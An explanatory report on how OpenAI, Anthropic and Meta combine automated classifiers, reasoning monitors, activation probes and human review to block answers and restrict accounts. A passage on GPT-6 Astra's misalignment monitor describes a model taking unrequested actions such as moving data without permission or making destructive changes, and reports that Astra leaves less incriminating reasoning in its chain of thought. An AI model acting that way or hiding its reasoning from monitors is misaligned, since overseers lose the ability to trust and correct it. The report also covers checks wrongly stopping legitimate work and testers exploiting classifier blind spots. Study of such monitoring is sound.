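# Automated safety systems in place of human reviewers at frontier AI developers

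## What do automated systems and human reviewers each do?

Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid uses such as planning violence, writing malware and sexually exploiting children. They enforce these rules with both software and staff. An automated safety system is software that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs or users and acts on the result without a person deciding each case. In human review, a trained person reads a flagged case and decides what to do. Social media firms have long combined the two to police what their users post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, so the company has a chance to stop harmful ones before anyone reads them.

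An example shows which decisions software makes and which staff make. Suppose a man has spent several evenings complaining to ChatGPT about the manager who fired him. One night he writes that she will be sorry, and asks how to find out when she leaves work and how to get past the front desk of her building. He may be drafting a thriller, or he may mean it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the steps in handling such a message.

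### From refusal to referral

The model he is talking to makes the first decision. OpenAI trains it to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to keep answering neutral questions about violence in history, the news or prevention. Under an approach that OpenAI calls safe completion, the model can decline only the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with caution. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one that might otherwise look innocent. No person takes part at this stage, and a refusal by itself does not affect the man's account.

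Separate software checks the exchange as well. Much of it consists of classifiers, which are models that assign content to a category, such as harmful or harmless, usually with a score. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads the conversation, reasons about a written policy and then gives a verdict. It is slower than a classifier and costs more to run. Developers can run the two in sequence, as OpenAI does in its two-tier monitor. They also use simpler tools, especially hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* page, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018.

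When the check finds something, the usual consequence is mild. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a blocked response as the typical outcome, with bans only "in a very limited set of circumstances". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a further option. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation.

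A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts. The table shows how one threshold might work on 100 invented conversations, ten of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the system catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The nine harmless conversations that the system flagged are false positives. If the developer lowers the threshold, the system might catch nine of the ten harmful conversations but also flag 25 harmless ones, raising recall to 90% and lowering precision to 26%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members build the most capable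 models, treats this trade-off as inherent in detection. OpenAI has had to adjust its system to increase recall. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it admitted that some content had slipped through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said that it was tuning the thresholds.

The table makes the system's flags look more reliable than they are, because it assumes a high base rate, with one in ten of all conversations truly harmful. If the rate were one in a thousand and the classifier performed exactly as before, then out of 100,000 conversations it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A flag on the dismissed man's conversation is therefore weak evidence about him, even if the classifier is good.

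A flagged conversation can trigger an automatic response, human review, or both. The range of automatic responses is growing. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone appears to be fixating on violence.

OpenAI's pages differ on whether human review of flagged cases is routine or discretionary. In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI says that trained personnel assess an account or conversation once the system flags it. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page, which the company updated six days later and which covers its services generally, says only that the team "may review flagged content".

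When a person reviews a flagged case, they see the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time as well as the sentence that triggered the flag. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance, which is the difficulty with a man who may be writing a thriller. The reviewer can find a violation or a sign that the user may act, dismiss the case or give it low priority, or escalate it to a slower, more expensive or more expert stage, which may be a model or a person. The Frontier Model Forum says people may be better at judging cases in the grey areas of a policy, but that manual review is slow, hard to scale, and exposes private conversations to employees.

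Account-level enforcement is action against a user, as opposed to blocking one answer. OpenAI's main forms are a warning, which leaves access intact; a temporary safety suspension, which removes access for a set time; and a closure, which may be permanent. After a ban for violence, the company also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Its April statement says that this ban follows human review. OpenAI may also pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats over violence, but the announcement did not promise that a person would approve each pause. The rules on child sexual abuse material also escalate in steps. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that ChatGPT stops the conversation at once and OpenAI may suspend the account, but permanent closure comes only after "a separate review".

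The man can appeal a suspension, but appealing does not restore his access while he waits. OpenAI commits to reviewing appeals but does not specify who reviews them. Anthropic's Safeguards team can investigate why an account was disabled, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Those figures are weak evidence of how well anyone judges dangerous conversations, because the company also bans accounts for breaches such as signing up from an unsupported country, and because most banned users never appealed.

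Very few cases reach the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. It reserves deeper investigation for cases with signs of serious real-world harm, scores the risk against structured criteria, and notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. The man would not have to name a target, a weapon and a date to qualify. If he had threatened only himself, OpenAI would not automatically refer him to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. People make the decision, and they can refer a case they shouldn't or fail to refer one they should. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has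 been kicked off* reports that OpenAI banned the account of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting suspect without telling the authorities.

### Blocking an answer and punishing a user

Blocking a response, unlike banning an account, has to happen while the model is writing. A classifier trained for the purpose can check a response as the model generates it, whereas a human reviewer would have to delay every answer for every user. Anthropic says its classifiers must handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that speed and volume, only software can practically decide what to block.

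Punishment can usually wait a few hours, and waiting brings evidence that did not exist at the time of the block. A reviewer can read three weeks of messages and see whether the manager in them is a fictional character or a real person. Some conduct, such as an automated influence campaign, looks harmful only in aggregate. To find accounts behaving this way, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together.

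Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A user whose prompt is wrongly blocked can rephrase it, and OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked* page directs complaints to customer support. A wrongful ban cuts someone off from the service and perhaps from work that depends on it, which is why a formal appeal exists, but an appeal to OpenAI cannot undo a police visit. A developer can therefore defend a low threshold for blocking and still need much better evidence before it bans users. Using one flag for both is dangerous because, with the threshold in the table, a company that banned every user behind a flagged conversation would be wrong about nine people out of seventeen.

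Automatic chat endings and short suspensions don't fit clearly into either category. They can take effect almost as fast as a block, but a suspension applies to the person, so it also prevents harmless use while it lasts.

### The jobs people hold

Reading flagged conversations is only one of the jobs that a company can give to people. Human oversight, the wider term, takes in at least five:

- Writing policy. Someone has to decide what counts as a violation. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the company's usage policy and has outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health test it against the model's answers to difficult prompts.
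- Labelling examples. People mark or compare samples, and models learn from their judgments. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes human trainers who review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the safer ones. Nobody in this job is looking at a live case.
- Reviewing flagged cases. This is the reader of the dismissed man's conversation.
- Deciding appeals and referrals. These people can reverse a decision that someone or something else has made, or carry it outside the company to the police.
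- Auditing what the system did not flag. The two harmful conversations that the classifier missed in the table lie among 83 that the review queue never contains, so even a perfect reviewer of flagged cases would not find them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping logs for this purpose, so that developers can search past traffic for the blind spots of their classifiers, though it concedes that users may not want their conversations kept. Anthropic's threat intelligence work also draws on material from outside the company, including hacker forums.

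A company can keep people in one of these jobs and remove them from another. Anthropic did something like this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. People could still apply their judgment through the rules, while a model did much of the work of producing the examples. In safety tests before a release, Anthropic has its own models grade Claude's responses and uses human review as an additional check on the grades. A company could also employ hundreds of labellers but ban users without anyone reading their conversations first.

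### Supporting reviewers and replacing them

Within a single job, software can either support human reviewers or replace them. It supports them when it sorts their queue, moves the most serious cases to the top or summarizes a long conversation, but leaves the decision to a person. It replaces them when it makes the final decision. A practical test is to ask whether accounts would still be banned if every reviewer were absent for a day. If the accounts in the queue would stay open until someone returned, the software is supporting the reviewers. If the bans would go out anyway, it has replaced them in that job, even if the company still employs people to hear appeals.

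Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as an example of human review, combines the two arrangements. Software supports authorised employees, who assess flagged content when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold or the context is complex. When confidence meets the threshold and the context looks simple, the software can decide the case without them, so the threshold also determines how much of the work people do.

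Software meant only to rank conversations for review can end up deciding some cases, even if nobody planned it. If reviewers have time for only ten of the seventeen flagged conversations in the table, the ranking software has in effect cleared the other seven. The company could truthfully say that people make all its enforcement decisions, since a person approved every ban, but software would still have made most of the decisions to leave a user alone.

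The phrase "human oversight" therefore conveys little unless it is clear what the humans do. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which introduces the figures that the company must publish under European platform law, describes automated systems as "supplemented by human oversight and safeguards". That description would fit a company whose staff read every flagged conversation before acting, but also one whose staff wrote the policy, set the threshold and afterwards reviewed only appeals from users.

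## How does an automated system decide what to block?

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have described run a check that uses little computing power on everything, then a more demanding check on whatever the first one flags. This avoids most of the delay and computing power that would be needed for a highly capable model to check every message and answer against the developer's full rules before anything reached the user. Most of that checking would be spent on harmless requests, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets.

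### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such design. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and use a person's files. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat, but treated it as if it could as a precaution. That decision required extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weapons requests and to keep its answers on sensitive biology general, and built a monitor around the model in case the training failed.

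The monitor has two parts. A fast topic classifier determines whether a piece of text is about biology. It does not judge whether the text is dangerous, so a question about houseplants counts as much as a question about anthrax. If the text is not about biology, this check ends there. If it is, the system passes the text to a reasoning monitor, which works out where the content falls in a written taxonomy of biological threats and therefore whether the user may see it. OpenAI lists three main categories:

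- Biological weaponization is help with processes that belong to real bioweapons work and are unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology is help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine and drug researchers do such work too, which is why the category is called dual-use.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations and overviews that would not directly enable anyone to run an experiment or obtain materials for high-risk work.

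The system scans all of the agent's traffic. In each turn of a conversation, it checks the user's message, the model's calls to external tools and the final answer. Checking the tool calls matters because an agent may run several searches or programs before it writes to the user, and a check on the final answer alone would come after they had run.

This division of work makes some mistakes by the topic classifier much less serious than others. The reasoning monitor can still let through a cookery question mislabelled as biology, but it never receives a biology question mislabelled as cookery. OpenAI therefore chose a threshold at which the topic classifier would catch at least 95% of biology-related content in a sample resembling real traffic, and accepted that some unrelated text would also go to the reasoning monitor.

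### A vaccine question, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy student asks ChatGPT agent why some vaccines that contain live virus spoil when they get warm, and what manufacturers do about it. Her question is harmless, but it touches on a sensitive subject. The design would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The topic classifier scores her message. A question about viruses in vaccines is plainly biology, so the score is above the threshold and the message goes to the reasoning monitor.
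2. The reasoning monitor compares the message with the taxonomy. Stabilising a virus appears in the high-risk category, but the student has asked for a general explanation, which belongs in the low-risk one. The system lets the message through.
3. The agent looks for a public health page on vaccine storage, and the system checks that tool call in the same way.
4. The model writes that heat damages the virus, that manufacturers freeze-dry some vaccines and that clinics keep them in refrigerators. The reasoning monitor places this answer in the low-risk category too, and the student reads it.

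She then asks for a complete laboratory procedure for stabilising a particular virus, because she wants to understand a project in her department. A usable procedure would fall into the high-risk category whatever her reasons. The model's training should lead it to reply in general terms. If it wrote out the procedure anyway, the reasoning monitor should block the answer.

The student has done nothing wrong, but the taxonomy classifies information by what it would enable, which a monitor can judge from the text. It doesn't consider her intent because a monitor mostly can't judge that from the text. OpenAI's remedy for people in her department was a trusted access programme, which it was still building when the agent launched. The programme would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block weaponization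 content for them.

### Rules learned from examples and rules read from a page

The two parts of this monitor get their rules in different ways. A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples. Its developer supplies many texts marked "biology" or "not biology", and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. The finished classifier is fast, but it contains no written rule that a person could read. If the company later changes which content it permits, it usually has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

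A policy-reading model receives the rules as text, together with the content to be judged, each time it runs. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of this kind that anyone can download. A developer gives it a written policy and a message, and it returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. Zentropi, a company that makes content-labelling software, offers a smaller model called CoPE that also takes a policy and a piece of content but returns only a label. Leaving out the reasoning makes CoPE faster but gives a person less to examine when a label looks wrong.

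OpenAI now uses a model of this kind in its own products. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the second part of its monitor as "a specially trained safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". The words "specially trained" suggest that the two approaches overlap, since a model can read a policy at run time and also be trained beforehand to apply similar policies.

Each approach has trouble with different cases. A policy-reading model can apply a new rule immediately, even to content for which no labelled examples exist. But a rule against "meaningfully uplifting" help doesn't define "meaningful", so the model has to interpret it. Labelled examples can settle such questions one by one, but a classifier trained on them may do badly with content unlike those examples.

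### One classifier for the question and the answer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer.

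An answer often makes little sense without its question. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two. A classifier that reads only the prompt must decide before the model has written anything, when it may still be unclear what the user will get. Cunningham and colleagues found that determined testers could exploit both weaknesses.

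The replacement is an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt by itself. While the model is writing, the classifier reads the answer in small batches of tokens, each in the context of the conversation so far, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch would be slow, so the system stores its earlier computations and processes only the new tokens. The researchers did not need a new training method because their standard prompt classifier, fine-tuned from a small model called Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges.

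In tests, the exchange classifier resisted attack better than the older pair of classifiers, but it took about 50% more compute to run because it used a model the size of Haiku to read the answers. The older system used an even smaller model for this.

To use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small one reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block. Unlike OpenAI's topic classifier, Anthropic's small classifier looks for signs of harm, so it need not pass on an ordinary biology lesson. Because its flags only lead to another check, the researchers could set its threshold low without refusing many harmless requests. It passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

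The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, or roughly one unit per exchange compared with three. Running the large classifier on 100 exchanges would therefore take 300 units. In the cascade, the small classifier runs on all 100 exchanges and the large one runs on ten, which takes 100 + 30 = 130 units. The small classifier accounts for 100 of those 130 units, or 77%, which matches the share the researchers report.

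The whole cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated large classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three even if it had run alone, so splitting the work accounted for only part of the saving. The small classifier used more than three quarters of the remaining compute, so any further large saving had to come from there.

### Reading the model's activations

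Cunningham and colleagues found that saving in work that the guarded model had already done. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

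*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Training a probe is difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as the answer appears. A harmful answer may open with ordinary sentences, and a probe that learned to score those sentences as harmful would interrupt many harmless answers. The researchers therefore used a training objective that gives the most weight to the tokens that matter most to the verdict. The probe can then score an opening as harmless even if the text becomes harmful later.

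They also averaged the raw score, *w* · *a* + *b*, over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd token could not flag a whole exchange. Suppose the window covers ten tokens, one with a raw score of 6 and nine with a raw score of −2. The average is −1.2, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 23%. The odd token alone would have produced a probability above 99%.

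In the final system, a probe screens all traffic. When it flags something, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier that reads the text. The combination works better than either alone because the two detect partly different signs of harm. The table puts the compute comparisons reported by Cunningham and colleagues on a common scale.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost, with the single exchange classifier at 100 |
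| --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | about 67 |
| Single exchange classifier | 100 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | about 19 |
| Cascade with probes | under 2.5 |

The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model they guarded. If that figure also holds for the older pair in the table, the final system adds less than 1%, which gives a developer little financial reason to leave any conversation unchecked.

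OpenAI adopted the same idea in July 2026 for higher-risk uses of two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Its activation classifiers detect patterns that indicate the model may be about to produce harmful content. When they detect one, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, and the user may notice only a short delay.

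Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a new set of activation classifiers for each one, whereas a classifier that reads text can check the output of any model. Activation classifiers also require access to the model's internals, so an outside company that receives only the text of the answers could not use them.

### Watching the user and watching the model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, combines these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that scans all conversations for two subjects, biology/chemistry and cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers, some of them based on activations, run in parallel. If any of them flags the text, the safety reasoner places the model's response in the taxonomy and blocks it if it is high-risk. Activation classifiers can also pause an answer partway through, as they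 do on GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also trains Astra's own refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, to keep both from failing on the same cases. A monitor adds little protection if it misses what the model misses. These details describe Astra at release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed cards for newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

Astra also came with a misalignment monitor. Unlike the systems described so far, which look for users who misuse the model, it looks for cases in which the model itself does something the user did not ask for, such as transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes. It reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is becoming less useful for this purpose, since OpenAI's *Safety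 overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

The misalignment monitor runs alongside the model and does not hold each action for approval. This avoids delays in long tasks, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. When the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review what the model did and decide whether it is safe to resume.

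Software that connects to Astra through OpenAI's API gets less protection. Conversations that the monitor stops there cannot resume. Some requests carry no identifier linking them to earlier ones. For these, the monitor can send an alert but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically.

Automated checks will sometimes stop harmless work too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before the release that the checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

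### After a block

An automated system can pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect restricted kinds of cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. The user still gets an answer, but from a model much less skilled at developing attacks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it permits some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

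OpenAI lets users choose whether to switch models. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI expected them to hinder harmless users too. It therefore added an option in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, to retry a prompt on a less capable model. Under either arrangement, a false positive does less harm, because a programmer with an innocent question gets a weaker answer instead of none. A developer can then set a lower threshold for flagging prompts than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

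Blocked requests can also lead to action against a user's account. When an Astra user's activity reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may escalate the account for "deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review". It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or withdraw the user's access to the model's advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In more serious cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the user.

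Many people reach the model through another company's app, and a penalty on that company's account would affect all of them. OpenAI therefore lets these companies attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so it can act against one person without affecting the others.

Astra can also behave differently for different users. OpenAI trained it with a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would ordinarily do. OpenAI's monitors also use more context when they check these accounts. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers because of what one of them asked earlier.

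Companies can loosen the rules in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI runs separate programmes for vetted biologists and security researchers, who get help that its monitors would otherwise block. It still monitors these users and does not permit the highest-risk kinds of assistance.

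### Where people enter the design

People wrote the taxonomy that the reasoning monitor applies. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and use it as a weapon. They looked for steps that an attacker could not skip, that many kinds of attacker would face and that an AI model could make much easier. OpenAI then used this analysis to decide which information belonged in each category. Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution, a set of written rules from which a model generates training examples.

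Experts also supply some of the labels. Biology experts hand-labelled the difficult cases that OpenAI used to test its reasoning monitor, and compared their judgments to keep them consistent. Many of these cases lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology, where the vaccine student's second question might fall. For the topic classifier, OpenAI used synthetic labels. Mistakes in those labels are less likely, because deciding whether a text is about biology takes much less expertise than deciding whether it would help someone make a weapon.

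People also choose the threshold. OpenAI started from how much biology content it wanted its topic classifier to catch. For the large classifier in Anthropic's cascade, Cunningham and colleagues started from how often they were willing to interrupt people. They set the threshold so that the classifier, running alone, would flag one in every thousand conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the small classifier's threshold so that it would send the vast majority of known attacks from Anthropic's internal tests to the next stage. Data alone can't determine the right threshold, because the choice depends on how the company weighs missing a threat against interrupting a student.

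After launch, people repair the system when it fails. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI assigned a team to collect reports of failures from social media, outside researchers and the agent's own traffic. The team confirms that the monitor missed something, then patches the software, rewrites the policy or asks for the model to be retrained. Its members may read a conversation that exposed a flaw, but only after the system has let it through. Normally, nobody at OpenAI reads a user's questions before the monitor allows or blocks the answer.

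## How much of this work have developers automated, and why?

Software does almost all of the blocking of answers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and people never did much of it. The larger changes since 2023 are that OpenAI has begun to let software restrict users as well as answers, and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, has given language models many of the cases its reviewers used to decide.

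### OpenAI's steps since 2023

In August 2023 OpenAI proposed that companies use GPT-4, then its most capable model, to moderate content. Specialists would write a policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 would read the policy and label the same examples without seeing their answers. When the labels differed, the specialists would prompt the model to explain its labels and clarify the wording that had caused the difference. OpenAI claimed that this could cut policy development from months to hours. It also expected more consistent labels and less mental strain on moderators, though it wanted people to keep checking the results.

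The proposal centred on labelling. OpenAI has since connected its automated checks to stronger actions.

| Date | What the software checks | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 (proposal) | Any content that a written policy covers | A label |
| March 2025 | Requests to GPT-4o's image generator, and the images | A blocked request or image |
| April 2025 | Conversations with the model o3, for biological threats | A blocked answer |
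| July 2025 | All of ChatGPT agent's traffic, for biological threats | A blocked answer |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's own actions | A paused or ended conversation |
| October 2026 (announced) | Chats, for signs that someone is fixating on violence | An ended chat, then perhaps a paused account |
| November 2026 | Requests for child sexual abuse material | An ended chat, perhaps a suspended account |

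The 2025 monitors judged whether a text or an image broke a rule. The October 2026 violence measure requires judging a person's state of mind, and its consequences can carry over into that person's later chats.

OpenAI announced the chat endings and account pauses on 30 October and expected to start rolling them out within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company did not define the warning signs and acknowledged that it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

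OpenAI is also working to apply stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if the person's chats contain no sign of violent intent. A wrong prediction therefore restricts an adult who has done nothing suspicious. The adult can correct it by proving their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figures on how often these mistakes happen.

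The November rules on child sexual abuse material work in a similar way. When ChatGPT stops a conversation, it also displays a warning and hides the chat from a signed-in user's history. A suspended user gets an email giving the reason for the suspension and its length, which can increase with repeated violations. Business Today reports that the measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not business or education workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex.

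In August 2025 OpenAI described a more prominent role for its staff. TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti* quotes the company's statement that conversations in which users plan to harm others go to a small team that knows the usage policies and can ban accounts. In April 2026 the company still described human review before a ban for violence. The new pauses add a lighter penalty that may take effect without human review. OpenAI seems to be reserving human review for permanent restrictions, although it has not promised that a person will conduct the "separate review" that the November rules require before a permanent closure.

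### What chatbot developers leave unpublished

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many people review flagged conversations or what share of flags a person reads. OpenAI's "small team" could be ten people or two hundred. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day, so it is hard to believe a person studied each account. But some breaches need little study, so the total does not show how often software made difficult judgments.

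Google's position is broadly similar to theirs. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, explains that Google can restrict access to its chatbot, Gemini, after repeated violations, and that the restriction sometimes extends to the user's whole Google account. That would be a far heavier penalty than losing a chatbot for someone who keeps their email and photographs there. The article does not establish whether a person approves that wider restriction.

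Users often can't tell whether a person or software made a decision about their account. Kiến Thức describes a security researcher, known online as log4j, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI disabled for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had published articles about gaining administrator access to a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to look for vulnerabilities. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the flag. A reviewer could have misjudged the case, software could have acted alone, or the ban could have been correct.

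OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. The company promises anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to reporting how many chats ChatGPT ends, how many accounts it pauses or how many of those decisions a person sees. Its October announcement included none of these numbers.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers

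Meta has disclosed more than the chatbot developers, and more is known from its employees and from leaked documents. In January 2025 it cut back its older filters, which had scanned posts for any violation of its rules. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg explaining that the filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity content, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything, so they would miss more violations but remove fewer posts by mistake. The same announcement pointed to greater use of generative AI, so Meta was not retreating from automation altogether.

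A few months later, Meta turned to automating the review of planned changes to its apps. Teams of reviewers had long checked whether such changes might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) cites internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Now people review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for their opinion.

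Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The "low-risk" label is also open to question, because the system relies on a questionnaire completed by the product team, and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, was more favourable, arguing that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, provided that people check it.

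Meta was already automating its risk reviews in April and May 2025, according to an employee who spoke to NPR. In the same period, the company reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some areas of content policy. It was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, which gave reviewers more time for suspicious ones.

Drawing on the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in 2025 Meta moved to language models about half of the moderation requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), based on the same reporting, also gives the figure of half but does not date it to 2025. Because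 the 90% target covers only certain content types, people may still decide a large share of other cases.

Meta publicly described a more gradual change. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce the new systems over "the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It has long used thousands of them, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of its tests. If The Decoder's date is right, language models had already taken over half of the requests before Meta published that condition. Meta may have applied similar tests privately, but outsiders could not see whether the models passed.

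Meta still relies on human experts to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and inform the police when the law requires it. But it has automated much of the help that users see before they reach those experts. An AI support assistant typically replies in under five seconds and can explain why Meta removed a post, show the options for appeal and track what happens next.

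### Meta's figures and its employees' objections

Meta's main evidence comes from its own tests, in which its language models made 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the available accounts do not explain what counted as an error or which languages were tested, and that nobody has independently verified the results.

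The reports also don't specify which model Meta tested. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and results for one model might not hold for the other.

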